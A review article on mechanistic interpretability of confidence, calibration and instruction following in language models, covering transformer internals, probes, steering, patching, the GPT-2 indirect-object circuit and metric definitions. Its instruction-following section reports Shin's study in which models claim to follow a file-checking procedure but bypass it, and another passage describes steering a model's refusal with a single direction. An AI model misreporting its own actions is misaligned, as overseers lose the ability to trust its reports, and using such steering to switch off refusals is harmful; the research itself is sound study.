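# Mechanistic interpretability of confidence and instruction following in language models

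## How researchers look inside a language model

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a neural network computes its outputs. Researchers record the numbers that a network produces between input and output, work out what those numbers represent, and change some of them to see how the output changes. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) compares this to a programmer reconstructing readable source code from a compiled program. The name originally distinguished the field from methods that explain a prediction using only inputs and outputs. But plenty of older research also looked inside networks, and researchers still disagree about how to distinguish that work from mechanistic interpretability.

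The first detailed results on language models covered narrow behaviours, such as choosing between two names at the end of a sentence, where one next word is right and the others are wrong. Researchers now use the same methods to study how confident a model is in an answer, whether that confidence is calibrated (matches the share of answers that are right), and whether the model follows instructions. These broader properties are harder to study, and the reasons are easiest to see after one narrow case.

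### The parts of the model

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given a sequence of tokens, it assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. To produce an answer, software picks a token based on these probabilities, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again. Nearly all current language models are transformers. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the parts of a transformer in the order they compute.

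Each token first becomes a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, by lookup in a table. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. A layer contains an attention block and an MLP block (for multi-layer perceptron; many papers call it a feed-forward network), and each block adds its output to the vector x that it received:

x′ = x + Attention(x), then x″ = x′ + MLP(x′)

The residual stream is the running vector at each token position. Blocks only add to it, so the vector after the last layer is the original token vector plus the output of every block.

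Attention blocks move information from one token position to another. Each block consists of several heads that run in parallel. At position i, a head computes a weight aᵢⱼ for every position j up to and including i, with the weights adding up to 1, and then adds this to the residual stream:

Σⱼ aᵢⱼ · xⱼ · W

Here W is a matrix that the head learned in training. "The head attends to *Mary*" means only that the weight on the position of "Mary" is large. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the two halves of a head separately. The query and key matrices determine where the head takes information from, and the value and output matrices determine what it carries across. An MLP block, by contrast, processes each position on its own. It multiplies the vector by a matrix and applies a simple nonlinear function to each resulting number. The results are the activations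 of the block's neurons, and each neuron adds its own fixed vector in proportion to its activation.

In modern models, layer normalisation comes before each block and again after the last one. It subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift. Llama 2 and other recent models drop the subtraction and divide by the root mean square of the entries.

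Last comes the unembedding, a matrix with one column per vocabulary token. The dot product of the final vector with a token's column is that token's logit, and the softmax function exponentiates the logits and divides by their total to give probabilities. Because the final vector is a sum, each logit is a sum too. Leaving the normalisation aside:

logit of token t = sum over all components of (component's output) · (column for t)

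A researcher can therefore measure how much one head raised the score of "Mary". Many analyses treat the normalisation as a constant, which is risky when studying confidence. A component can add a large vector that favours no token, and the normalisation then shrinks the contributions of all the other components, which flattens the probabilities.

### The basic tools

An activation, written h below, is the vector that the model computes at one layer and one token position. Some tools only read h. Others change it while the model runs, and only these can support a claim about causes.

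A probe is a small classifier or regression trained on activations, usually of the form

prediction = g(W·h + b)

with g a softmax for categories and nothing at all for a plain number. To build a probe for correctness, a researcher runs the model on a few thousand questions, saves h at the end of each one, marks each answer right or wrong, and fits W and b to predict the mark. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, stress the limit of the method: a good probe shows that the information is present in h, and later layers may still make no use of it. The logit lens needs no training. It applies the unembedding to the vector from a middle layer, as if the model ended there, and lists the tokens with the highest logits.

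Individual neurons make poor units to read, because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. One explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that networks represent more concepts than they have dimensions by giving them nearly perpendicular directions. A sparse autoencoder is an attempt to recover the directions. This auxiliary network turns h into a much longer list z, most of whose entries are zero, and then rebuilds h from z with a decoder D. Training minimises

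‖h − D(z)‖² + λ·‖z‖₁

where the first term penalises a bad reconstruction and the second penalises activity in z. Each entry of z, together with its direction, is a feature. Researchers name a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most, so the name is a hypothesis. Training is fickle as well: features that almost never activate can take up 10 to 50% of a poorly tuned autoencoder, according to Barez and colleagues' survey.

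In steering, a researcher adds a vector v, scaled by a strength a, to the activation h at a chosen layer, so that h becomes h + a·v. Researchers often compute v by taking the mean activation on one set of prompts and subtracting the mean on a contrasting set. If the behaviour shifts as expected, the direction has some causal influence on it, although adding v may also disturb other features.

Activation patching takes its replacement value from another run of the model. The researcher runs a second, altered prompt, copies one activation from it into the first run, and computes

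effect = M(normal run) − M(patched run)

where M is a score such as the difference between two logits. Path patching is a finer version that changes only what one component passes to another. Ablation removes a component's contribution altogether. Setting its output to zero is the obvious way to do that, but later layers may depend on the usual value, so many researchers substitute an average over a reference set of prompts. The average keeps whatever is constant across those prompts and erases whatever varies.

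A circuit is a subset of components and connections that accounts for a behaviour. ACDC, an automatic search method, works backwards from the output, patching each connection in turn and deleting those with an effect below a threshold. It needs a separate run for every connection it tests. Edge attribution patching needs much less computation because it estimates all the effects from two forward passes and one backward pass, multiplying each change in activation by the gradient of M. These estimates are inexact because they rely on a linear approximation of a nonlinear model.

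### A worked case: indirect object identification

GPT-2 small is a 2019 model from OpenAI with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", it continues with "Mary", the indirect object. Wang, Variengien and colleagues set out to explain this one behaviour in terms of individual attention heads in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022).

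The task suits the tools unusually well because it has one correct token and one wrong rival, so researchers can focus on explaining the logit difference between them. Over 100,000 generated sentences, the correct name's logit was higher by 3.56 on average, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1 over the wrong name, and it was higher in 99.3% of the sentences. The correct name's mean probability was only 49%, since the model also assigns probability to the rest of its vocabulary. The model therefore looks nearly certain by one measure and undecided by another on the same prompts. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), an audit of the same model, still gives the single-token answer as a reason for choosing this task.

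For each sentence Wang and colleagues made a twin with the same grammar and three unrelated names, which leaves no name as the right answer. Patching from the twin removes the information about who is who. They started at the logits and traced influence backwards. In the order in which the model computes, the circuit they found works as follows:

1. At the second "John", duplicate token heads attend to the first "John" and write its position into the residual stream. Induction heads get to the same place by a detour. They attend to "went", the word after the first "John", where previous token heads have already recorded which word came before.
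2. At the final "to", four S-inhibition heads (S for the subject, John) attend to the second "John" and pass on what they find there. The effect is to lower the next group's attention to John.
3. Also at "to", three name mover heads attend to the name that is left, "Mary", and copy it to the output.

Separate experiments support most of these steps. On average, the name movers put 59% of their attention on the correct name. When the team passed name vectors through those heads' value and output matrices, the same name came out among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, against under 20% for an average head. Patching the S-inhibition heads moved the name movers' attention back towards the first "John". The information passed between the groups is mostly about position. Changing only the position signal from the duplicate token and induction heads caused at least 88% of the drop from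 patching the S-inhibition heads, while changing the repeated name but keeping its position caused less than 8%.

Two more heads attend to a name and lower its logit, the opposite of what the name movers do. Wang and colleagues speculate that these negative name movers hedge the model's predictions, reducing its loss when it is wrong. If so, even this small circuit has a part that regulates confidence.

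When the team ablated all three name movers together, the logit difference fell by a surprisingly small 5%, because other heads that do not normally fill this role took over. The team added eight of these backup heads to the circuit. A small effect from ablating a component is therefore poor evidence that the component was not contributing.

A circuit can reproduce a behaviour and still be missing many of the parts that the model uses. The 26-head circuit kept 87% of the logit difference when all the other heads were mean-ablated and the MLP blocks were left alone. A harder test removes the same heads from the circuit and from the full model, then checks whether their logit differences still match. They matched well when random sets or whole classes of heads were removed, but a search for the worst case found sets of heads for which the two differed by as much as 3.09, nearly the entire original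 difference. A simpler circuit, without the backup and negative heads, came closer to the full model's score than the 26-head circuit did (a gap of 0.1 against 0.46), yet it was easier to prove incomplete.

The account led to a correct prediction about when the model would fail. If the model rules out whichever name occurs twice, repeating both names should cause errors. When Wang and colleagues inserted a short sentence about Mary, the model's error rate rose from 0.7% to 23.4%; inserting the same sentence about John lowered it to 0.4%. They concede that someone could have found such prompts without knowing about the circuit. They also did not analyse the MLP blocks, although the model fails the task when every block after the first is removed. In a first look at GPT-2 medium, a larger version of the model, they found that some of the heads that directly affect the output do not attend to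 the two names, so the explanation does not carry over unchanged.

### From one token to broad properties

Thousands of replies satisfy the instruction "reply in under fifty words", so no single token is the correct one. Confidence is also hard to check, because one wrong answer doesn't show that a model was mistaken to report 80% confidence. Showing that requires the model's record over many questions.

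The labels therefore have to come from behaviour. Researchers run many prompts, score the responses, and look for activation patterns that correlate with the score. Topic, difficulty and length may also correlate with it, so a signal found this way needs further tests before anyone can call it confidence or compliance. Patching also becomes harder because closely matched pairs of prompts are not available. Swapping the names in a sentence changes one fact, but no comparable edit turns a question the model can answer into one it can't without changing anything else.

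Instruction following may also have no single mechanism. Wang and colleagues studied one task, using sentences generated from 15 templates, whereas instruction following includes keeping to word limits, using output formats, replying in a particular language and much else. A model could handle each with separate machinery, in which case "instruction following" would describe a class of outcomes and correspond to nothing inside the model. Barez and colleagues also note that most circuit discovery methods account for the choice of one specific token, and behaviour that unfolds over many tokens remains hard to trace.

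According to Rai and colleagues, Zou and colleagues, who introduced representation engineering in 2023, divided the study of model internals into bottom-up and top-down approaches. Circuit research is bottom-up because it starts from the smallest units and assembles them. The top-down approach, which researchers first used to study properties like confidence and instruction following, starts from a high-level behaviour and works towards finer detail. Researchers often do this by contrasting two sets of prompts, finding a direction that separates their activations, and steering the model along it.

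In an early test described by Barez and colleagues, Arditi and colleagues (2024) studied refusal. They took the difference between a model's mean activations on prompts it refuses and on prompts it should comply with, then searched across layers and token positions for the most effective vector. Steering with this vector strongly changed whether the model refused. Refusals vary in wording and topic, so it was not obvious beforehand that a single direction would be enough to change them. The direction may still be only part of how the model represents refusal, and Barez and colleagues caution that there may be other directions not yet found.

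In 2025, Ameisen and colleagues introduced attribution graphs, which return to the bottom-up approach with finer units. The method replaces a model's MLP blocks with cross-layer transcoders, relatives of the sparse autoencoder that approximate the blocks' outputs using a few active features. For one prompt, it calculates how much each feature contributed to later features and to the next token, with the attention patterns held fixed. The replacement model only approximates the original, and researchers must prune the graph heavily before they can read it. Each graph also covers only one token of one prompt, so explaining a whole reply, or a model's confidence across a thousand questions, would require combining many graphs.

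## Defining confidence, calibration and instruction following from a model's outputs

Researchers label confidence and compliance from a model's behaviour, so the labels depend on how they define each property. Two papers that report a "confidence direction" may have used labels for different properties, and the same is true of "instruction following". The meaning of any later claim about mechanisms depends on these definitions.

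### Four quantities called confidence

Suppose a model has answered a factual question. Researchers attach four different numbers to that answer and call each of them its confidence.

The answer log-probability is the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the exact words it produced:

log P(answer) = Σₜ log p(tokenₜ | question and earlier answer tokens)

Anyone with access to the logits can get an answer's log-probability with almost no extra computation, but the result depends on phrasing. Suppose we ask a model who wrote *Emma*, and it gives 50% to "Jane Austen", 40% to "Austen" and 10% to "Charlotte Brontë". The answer "Jane Austen" then scores log 0.5, although 90% of the probability is on one author. Long answers also tend to score lower than short ones, because each extra token adds a negative log-probability. Researchers often divide by the number of tokens to compensate.

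P(True) comes from a second run. The researcher shows the model the question and a proposed answer, asks whether the answer is true or false, and records the probability of the token "True", usually as a share of the combined probability of "True" and "False". Because the model evaluates one fixed answer, the other ways of phrasing that answer no longer affect the result, but the wording of the true-or-false question does.

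Researchers measure agreement across samples by asking the model the same question perhaps twenty times with random sampling, grouping the answers that mean the same thing, and calculating the share that match the original answer. In the *Emma* case, this share is about 90%. The method requires many runs and a rule for deciding when two answers mean the same thing.

Stated confidence is the number or phrase a model writes when a user asks how sure it is. Measuring it requires only the model's text output. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) point out in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* that most deployed models do not expose their token probabilities. A transformer's design does not guarantee that a written "90%" will match any of the other three numbers.

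The four measures can differ because answer log-probability and agreement depend on how the model spreads probability over possible answers, whereas P(True) and stated confidence estimate whether a particular answer is correct. If a model is asked to name a prime number below 100 and chooses evenly among the 25 options, each has a probability of 4%. Log-probability and agreement will then be very low, yet every answer is correct and P(True) should be close to 100%. A popular misconception can have the opposite effect. A model might answer that Sydney is the capital of Australia in 19 samples out of 20, but give "True" a probability below 50% when asked to check that answer.

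The gap narrows when the answer is a single token. Kumaran and colleagues cite earlier studies which found that token probabilities are well calibrated on multiple-choice and yes/no questions, and better calibrated than stated confidence. The problem of alternative phrasings mostly disappears in those settings. The same may not hold for a paragraph of free text.

### Calibration and discrimination

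Three standard scores compare a model's confidence with the correctness of its answers. For N answers, let cᵢ be the confidence in answer i, between 0 and 1, and let yᵢ be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.

Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the answers into bins by confidence, for instance 70–80% and 80–90%. In each bin b, which holds n_b answers, it compares the share that are right with the average confidence:

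ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) · |accuracy in b − mean confidence in b|

The Brier score is the mean squared distance between confidence and outcome, so lower is better:

Brier = (1/N) · Σᵢ (cᵢ − yᵢ)²

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures discrimination. The curve plots the share of right answers above a confidence threshold against the share of wrong answers above it, as the threshold moves. The area has a simpler reading in terms of pairs. With R right answers and W wrong ones,

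AUROC = (1 / (R·W)) · Σ s(cᵢ, cⱼ), summed over every right answer i and wrong answer j

where s is 1 if the right answer has the higher confidence, ½ if the two are tied and 0 otherwise. A score of 0.5 is what random numbers would get. AUROC uses only the ranking, so it works on raw log-probabilities, while ECE and the Brier score need numbers that someone can read as probabilities.

Suppose two models answer the same ten questions and each gets six right. Model A gives every answer 60% confidence, while Model B gives its right answers 95% and its wrong ones 75%.

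| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence on the six right answers | 60% | 95% |
| Confidence on the four wrong answers | 60% | 75% |
| ECE | 0 | 0.33 |
| Brier score | 0.24 | 0.2265 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 1 |

Model A's answers all fall in one bin, with 60% confidence and 60% accuracy, so its ECE is zero. Its Brier score is (6 × 0.4² + 4 × 0.6²) / 10 = 0.24, and all 24 right–wrong pairs are ties. Model B is off by 5 points on six answers and by 75 points on four, so its ECE is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.33. Its Brier score is (6 × 0.05² + 4 × 0.75²) / 10 = 0.2265, and it ranks every pair correctly.

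Model A is perfectly calibrated, but it gives right and wrong answers the same confidence, so its confidence doesn't help a user decide which answers to check. Model B is badly overconfident, but a user who rechecks every answer below 85% will catch all four errors. A researcher could also reduce Model B's ECE and Brier score to zero by relabelling 95% as 100% and 75% as 0%. No relabelling would separate Model A's right answers from its wrong ones. The researcher would need questions with known answers to choose the new labels, which may fail on new questions.

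The Brier score mixes the two properties. When all the answers in a bin share one confidence value, it splits exactly:

Brier = calibration term − resolution term + p(1 − p)

The calibration term is like ECE but squares the gaps. The resolution term measures how far accuracy in each bin differs from overall accuracy p. The score is 0 − 0 + 0.24 = 0.24 for Model A and 0.2265 − 0.24 + 0.24 = 0.2265 for Model B. The two are nearly equal because Model B's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones better than Model A's, which slightly outweighs Model B's poor calibration.

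Another weakness of ECE is that it depends on how the answers are binned. If all of Model B's answers go into one bin from 50% to 100%, the mean confidence is 87% and the accuracy is 60%, so the ECE becomes 0.27 even though the answers are the same.

Kumaran and colleagues asked Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model from Google, to choose a confidence class for its answers to trivia questions. They converted each class to the midpoint of its range and found an ECE of 0.12 and an AUROC of 0.71, which they call reasonably well calibrated. But an AUROC of 0.71 means that a random right answer gets higher confidence than a random wrong one only 71% of the time, counting ties as half. A model that reports the same high confidence for nearly every answer will have an AUROC close to 0.5, however often it is right.

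Calibration is a property of a set of answers. Model A gives 60% confidence on each of its ten questions and gets six right, so it is calibrated on those ten. On just the six it got right, it is underconfident by 40 points, although its stated confidence and activations on those questions are unchanged. So no single activation can be "calibrated". An activation may encode something like "60%", and a probe may read that value reliably, but whether 60% is accurate depends on how often the model is right on other questions where it has the same confidence. A probe that is calibrated on easy trivia can be overconfident on hard trivia without any change inside the model.

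### Passing a verifier

Researchers disagree about what counts as following an instruction. The most common definition, which IFEval (Zhou et al., 2023) uses, is that the output passes a check. IFEval has 541 prompts, mostly requests for short pieces of writing, with 25 types of constraint that a program can verify, such as a minimum number of words in capitals. The average prompt has about one and a half constraints.

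*Replay Failures as Successes* (2025) formally defines instruction following. An instruction consists of a task and a set of constraints, and a response follows it if the response satisfies every constraint. Code checks "hard" constraints, such as length and format, while "soft" ones, such as style, need a second language model as judge.

Verifiers are a convenient source of labels because they take little compute and are consistent, but they can pass a useless response. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (2025) gives the example of a request for a tiramisu recipe in which no word may appear twice. The reply "Mascarpone" satisfies the constraint but contains no recipe, while a good recipe would almost certainly repeat "the". *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (Purpura, Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore separates compliance from task accuracy, since a model can succeed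 at either one and fail at the other.

### Giving the right type of answer

A more lenient definition requires only that the response be the kind the user requested. If the user wants one of the letters A to D, a wrong letter still follows the instruction, but a correct explanation in prose does not. Lim and Lim (2025), in *The Atomic Instruction Gap*, call the share of responses that fall within the permitted set "label fidelity".

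In one study, 20 instruction-tuned models, compressed to 4-bit precision, answered questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. Only the labels of the options varied. Average accuracy was 63% with digits, 42% with letters and 33% with Roman numerals. Only an exact match counted as correct, so "B. Kidney" was marked wrong when the instruction asked for the letter alone. One model, the 14-billion-parameter Phi-3, scored 64% with digits and 0% with letters. Changing the labels can hardly have removed its knowledge of the subjects, so the zero must come from the form of its replies.

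In another experiment, Lim and Lim deleted the text of the options and left only the labels. Knowledge can't help with this task, so a model that picks a permitted label should score about 25%. The average score was 23% with digits but only 14% with letters. If a permitted label is right a quarter of the time, only a little over half of the replies in the letter condition were permitted labels. The test separates instruction following from knowledge well, but it also penalizes a model for pointing out that the options are blank, which many users would prefer.

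### Following a process

Some instructions specify how the model should do a task. An auditor may tell an assistant to open every file separately, but the finished summary will look the same whether or not it did. Definitions based on the final output don't capture this difference. For example, *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026), a study of failures in AI agents (models that act through software tools), defines "instruction unfollowing" as a final output that fails to satisfy some instruction, so a skipped step counts only if it shows in the output.

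Shin (2026), in *The Compliance Gap*, used the logs of tool calls instead. In the main experiment, six models had fifty files to check. They could read the files one at a time or send the whole lot to a batch tool. Shin then computed

compliance gap = share of sessions where the text claims compliance − share where the log shows it

No model read any file individually in the 60 sessions with the default wording. Claude Sonnet 4 agreed to the procedure in all ten of its sessions but bypassed it every time, a gap of 100 percentage points between agreement and compliance.

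Shin describes the default wording as "check these files". That wording doesn't ask the model to read the files separately, so unless the full prompt went further, the headline figure of 0% is weak evidence of disobedience. When the wording was "do NOT batch read", four of the six models complied 90 to 100% of the time, while Llama 3.3 70B complied 10% of the time and GPT-4o 0%. A single correction partway through the session fixed the behaviour in all 30 default sessions where Shin tried it. The work is a single-author preprint on models from 2024 and 2025.

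The comparison between tasks is more informative. Compliance averaged 97% when the model was told to record a reason for each decision, but 4% when it was told to mask personal data before analysing a document, even though the masking task had no batch tool to use as a shortcut. Shin attributes the difference to training that rewards good text without observing what the model did to produce it. This explanation fits the results, since recorded reasons appear in the text and masking mostly does not, but the experiments did not vary the training reward.

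Nine raters who saw only the text judged 29 pairs of sessions with almost no agreement (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.13, where 0 is chance level and 1 is full agreement), and by majority vote they recognised none of the 15 compliant sessions. Shin also offers a proof that text alone can never reveal the gap, but it assumes that the part of the behaviour that the text doesn't predict is statistically independent of the text, which comes close to assuming the conclusion. Even without the proof, a model's claim that it complied is poor evidence that it did.

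Reasoning models write out a trace of their working before the main reply, which makes part of the process visible. In *ReasonIF*, Kwon, Zhu and colleagues (2025) gave six open-weight reasoning models 300 questions, each with an instruction such as a word limit or a required language. They applied the same instruction either to the trace or to the main reply. Average compliance was 57.3% in the main reply and 15.6% in the trace. No model complied when instructed to write its trace in JSON (a structured data format) or entirely in capitals.

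Following an instruction such as "silently consider three options first" leaves no record in the model's output. Only examining the model's activations could show whether the model complied, if anything can.

### Changing the output because of the instruction

All the definitions so far count a model as following an instruction even if it satisfies the instruction by accident. A counterfactual definition requires that the model would have done something else without the instruction.

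Kwon and colleagues first ran each model without any instruction, then set its word limit at the 20th percentile of its own trace lengths. A model that ignores the limit will still meet it about 20% of the time, so a score of 20% means the instruction had no effect. With a fixed limit of, say, 500 words, a model that normally writes short traces would appear to follow the instruction even if it ignored it.

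Another approach keeps the input fixed and reverses the instruction. Farajidizaji and Raina (2026), in *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following*, asked models for the correct option and then for an incorrect one, for the sentiment of a text and then for the opposite, and for the answer to a sum and then for twice the answer. Their failure rate is

P(original answer under the changed instruction | correct answer under the normal instruction)

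The condition after the bar removes cases where the model could not have answered correctly, because it could then appear to comply with a request for a wrong answer without following the instruction.

On a school reading test, the failure rate fell from 96% in the smallest Qwen3.5 model (0.8 billion parameters) to 4% in the 27-billion-parameter model. The scoring considered only the four option letters, so random guessing would give 25% and can't explain the 4% rate. The arithmetic results are harder to interpret because the formula counts a reply as a failure only if it gives the original correct answer. If that answer is 12 and the instruction calls for 24, a reply of 30 also lowers the failure rate.

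A model that controls a robot can also succeed at a task without using the instruction if the scene nearly always goes with that task in the test set. *Beyond Linear Decodability* (2026) avoids this by holding the starting scene fixed while varying the instructed goal.

One prompt can show how the four definitions differ. Suppose the user writes, "Open capitals.txt, then name the capital of Australia in one word." The verifier counts the words in the answer, the type check tests whether the answer is the name of a city, the process check uses the log to test whether the model opened the file, and the counterfactual check reruns the prompt without "in one word".

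| What the model does | Passes verifier | Right type | Follows process | Output changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the file and replies "Sydney", with or without the length limit | yes | yes | no | no |
| Opens the file and replies "It is Canberra", or a full paragraph without the limit | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Opens the file and replies "Certainly", or "Certainly, it is Canberra" without the limit | yes | no | yes | yes |

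The only reply with the correct answer fails the verifier. For research on mechanisms, the last column matters most. The "Sydney" reply passes the word count, but the model would have written it anyway, so its activations may show no effect of the length limit. A changed output isn't sufficient either, since "It is Canberra" is much shorter than a paragraph but still breaks the limit. A good label for compliance therefore requires that the output satisfies the constraint and that it does so more often with the instruction than without it.

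### How well models comply, and what changes it

*Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* introduced IFBench, a set of 58 new verifiable constraints, to test whether models' skill at following precise instructions generalizes to constraints they have not seen before. It reported that GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, both strong models of early 2025, scored below 50%.

Results from business use also show frequent violations. In *The Instruction Gap*, Tripathi, Allu and Ahmed (2026) gave 13 models 600 customer queries with supporting documents and detailed rules on scope, format and tone. GPT-5 had the fewest violations, at 660, or more than one per query on average, and Gemini 2.0 Flash had the most, at 1,330. More accurate models did not always follow the rules better. GPT-4.1-mini answered 86% of queries correctly with 1,077 violations, while o4-mini answered 78% correctly with 812.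 The authors work for Yellow.ai, which sells AI systems to businesses, and they used Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge, although it was also one of the models tested and ranked third. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so the violation counts are already dated.

To study what affects whether models follow instructions, Purpura and colleagues generated 4,000 prompts for business writing, such as marketing emails, and tested seven models on them. Each prompt had between 1 and 20 constraints drawn from a pool of 21. Compliance varied widely by constraint. The two Llama 3 models organised text into lists with dashes at least 97% of the time when asked, compared with 34% for Qwen3 8B and 7% for an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1. All seven models scored 99% or more on avoiding contradictions, but marketing emails rarely contradict themselves even without the instruction, so that score is weak evidence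 that the instruction had any effect.

If a model satisfies each constraint in a prompt 95% of the time, independently, it satisfies all of ten constraints only 60% of the time and all of twenty only 36% of the time. Purpura and colleagues measured the share of a prompt's constraints that the response satisfies, which would stay at 95% in this example regardless of the number of constraints. In nearly all the models, this share still dropped noticeably beyond 15 constraints, so individual constraints had also become less likely to be satisfied. Some constraints also interfere with one another. Responses that included required keywords tended to miss a target for easy readability, probably because product vocabulary makes text harder to read.

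Compliance also depended on a constraint's position in the list. The Llama, Qwen3 and DeepSeek models followed early constraints more reliably, while Mixtral, Gemini and Claude did better on later ones. The advantage for early constraints could be partly an artefact, because only the longest lists have a nineteenth constraint, so the scores for late positions come entirely from prompts where compliance is lower anyway. The advantage for late constraints runs against that bias, so it is harder to dismiss as an artefact. Purpura and colleagues suggest that differences in architecture may be responsible, but they could not check this for the closed models.

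Two phrasings of the same requirement can produce different compliance rates. *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording* (2026) compares instructions that ask for the same count in different words, and checks every response with the same program. It mainly tests exact word counts, but also covers keyword counts and permitted ranges. Changing the phrasing affected both how often models complied and which models ranked highest. Some of the difference came from phrasing a count as something to avoid or exclude, but other wordings also had effects. The paper therefore reports each model's worst score across phrasings alongside its average.

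Farajidizaji and Raina found that the effect of wording depended on model size. They worded each instruction three ways, and the failure rate varied most between wordings in models with 4 to 9 billion parameters, where behaviour was shifting from ignoring the changed instruction to following it. Many interpretability experiments use models of about that size. A researcher who labels responses to a single phrasing could end up training a probe that detects how the model reacts to that phrasing, and only testing a second phrasing with the same verifier would reveal the mistake.

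## What counts as an internal confidence or compliance variable

Once researchers have fixed a definition of confidence or compliance, they can make three claims about it, each stronger than the one before:

1. A probe can decode the property from the model's activations.
2. Changing the signal changes the model's behaviour.
3. The model's computation matches a stated causal model in which the property is a variable.

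A weaker claim can hold when the stronger ones fail. Suppose a model's activations differ between easy and hard questions, but it writes "90%" whenever a user asks how sure it is. A probe could decode difficulty from the activations, but changing that signal would not change the stated confidence. Or suppose a researcher adds a vector that raises the logits of large numbers. This raises the stated confidence without changing whatever the model uses to estimate whether its answer is right.

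### Probes that work for the wrong reason

A probe with enough parameters can learn labels that have nothing to do with what the model represents. Hewitt and Liang introduced control tasks in 2019 to measure this. The researcher attaches random labels to something that recurs in the data, trains the same kind of probe to predict them, and computes

selectivity = accuracy on the real labels − accuracy on the random labels

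For a correctness probe trained on geography questions, the researcher could label all the questions about each country "right" or "wrong" by coin toss. The probe can predict these labels only by memorising each country's label. If it scores 80% on the real labels and 75% on the random ones, memorisation could explain most of its success. Researchers have proposed other remedies, such as measuring how accuracy grows with the complexity of the probe, but Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) note in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that researchers never settled how complex a probe should be.

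Even a very simple probe can rely on a surface cue. If a model does badly on questions that ask for a year, a probe can predict its errors by detecting requests for years. A control task won't expose this, because the cue does predict correctness in that dataset. A better comparison is a classifier given only the topic, length and wording of the question. For compliance with a word limit, the obvious cue is the length of the response so far.

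Testing a confidence probe on a different kind of question shows how much of what it learned is general. If a probe trained on trivia learned only to detect questions that ask for a year, it will be useless on arithmetic. But poor transfer doesn't prove that the model lacks a general confidence signal, because the probe may have combined that signal with cues that work only on the training questions.

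In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) tested how much a decodable property affects the output of Gemma-2-2B, a small model. They traced which sparse features raised a toxicity probe's score and which raised the next token's logit. Removing the features that contributed only to the probe cut its score from 102.5 to 41.3 and never changed the token. Removing the features that contributed only to the token changed the token every time and moved the probe score by less than 1.

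The team's selection of features partly guarantees this result, since the first set excludes every feature that the tracing had linked to the token. The features linked to both the probe and the token are more informative. Removing them cut the toxicity score by 66 points and changed the token in 38% of prompts. The same kind of removal for a truthfulness probe changed the token in 67% of prompts. Some of the information these probes detect therefore affects the output, but we can't tell how much from a probe's accuracy.

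### Steering outside the normal range

Steering tests the second claim directly, but it may create an activation that the model never produces by itself. In that case, a change in behaviour shows what the later layers can do with an unusual input, which may differ from what they do in a normal run.

A steering vector's effect may also be less specific than it looks. A vector that raises stated confidence by making large numbers more likely would also raise the model's estimate of a village's population. Averages can hide unreliable effects. For example, a vector that adds 30 points on half the prompts and subtracts 10 on the rest has an average effect of +10. If a researcher adds vectors for two instructions together, the combined effect may differ from the sum of their separate effects. Researchers studying conflicting instructions have also found directions that separate two kinds of response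 well but do not steer the model at all.

Strong steering can also produce damaged text that still passes a verifier. For example, a reply that turns into nonsense after ten words can still satisfy "use fewer than fifty words". Researchers need to check that the reply still does the task and that a random vector of the same norm doesn't have the same effect.

Steering with sparse autoencoder features does not avoid these problems. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) note in *MIB* that such features performed poorly against simple baselines in AxBench, a 2025 benchmark for steering methods. A feature whose top examples all seem to express doubt may still be a poor way to make a model doubtful.

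### Matching a causal model

A causal model is a set of variables with a rule for computing each one from the others. It is a causal abstraction of a network if researchers can map the network's activations onto its variables so that changing an activation has the same effect as changing the corresponding variable.

The main test is the interchange intervention, a form of activation patching in which the researcher makes the same swap in the causal model and in the network. Mueller and colleagues illustrate it with a causal model that adds two-digit numbers using a "carry" variable, which is 1 for 17 + 25 and 0 for 30 + 47. Running the causal model on 17 + 25 with the carry from 30 + 47 gives 32 instead of 42. If part of the network's activation holds the carry, copying that part from the 30 + 47 run into the 17 + 25 run should also make the network answer 32.

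The relevant part need not be a neuron or a whole activation. In general, an invertible function φ, called the alignment map, rewrites an activation h as a list of features, and the researcher assigns some of these to the variable. For a base input b and a counterfactual input c, the new activation is

h′ = φ⁻¹(the variable's features from φ(h_c), with all other features from φ(h_b))

Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of input pairs for which the network and the causal model give the same output after the swap. In distributed alignment search (DAS), φ is a rotation, and gradient descent finds the rotation that makes the outputs agree most often.

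Now consider a causal model of stated confidence:

question and answer → confidence → report

In the base run, the language model answers that the capital of France is Paris and reports 95% confidence. In the counterfactual run, it answers that the capital of Burkina Faso is Ouagadougou and reports 60%. The researcher copies the activations of features that may encode confidence from the second run into the first, before the model reports its confidence. If the causal model is right, the language model should now report 60% confidence in "Paris".

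That result would be encouraging, but two other explanations also predict it. The features might encode the number the model is about to write, or they might encode the answer "Ouagadougou", from which later layers compute a confidence. The researcher needs swaps for which the explanations predict different outputs.

| Change to the base run | Expected result if the features hold confidence | Result that counts against this |
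|---|---|---|
| Copy the features from the Burkina Faso run | Reports 60% | Still reports 95% |
| Copy them from a Burkina Faso run that asked for the chance of being wrong, where the model reported 40% | Reports 60% | Reports 40%, so the features hold the number to be written |
| Copy the features, then ask the model to repeat its answer | "Paris" | "Ouagadougou", so the features hold the answer |
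| Copy everything about the question and answer, but keep the original confidence features | Reports 95% | Reports 60%, so information reaches the report by another path |

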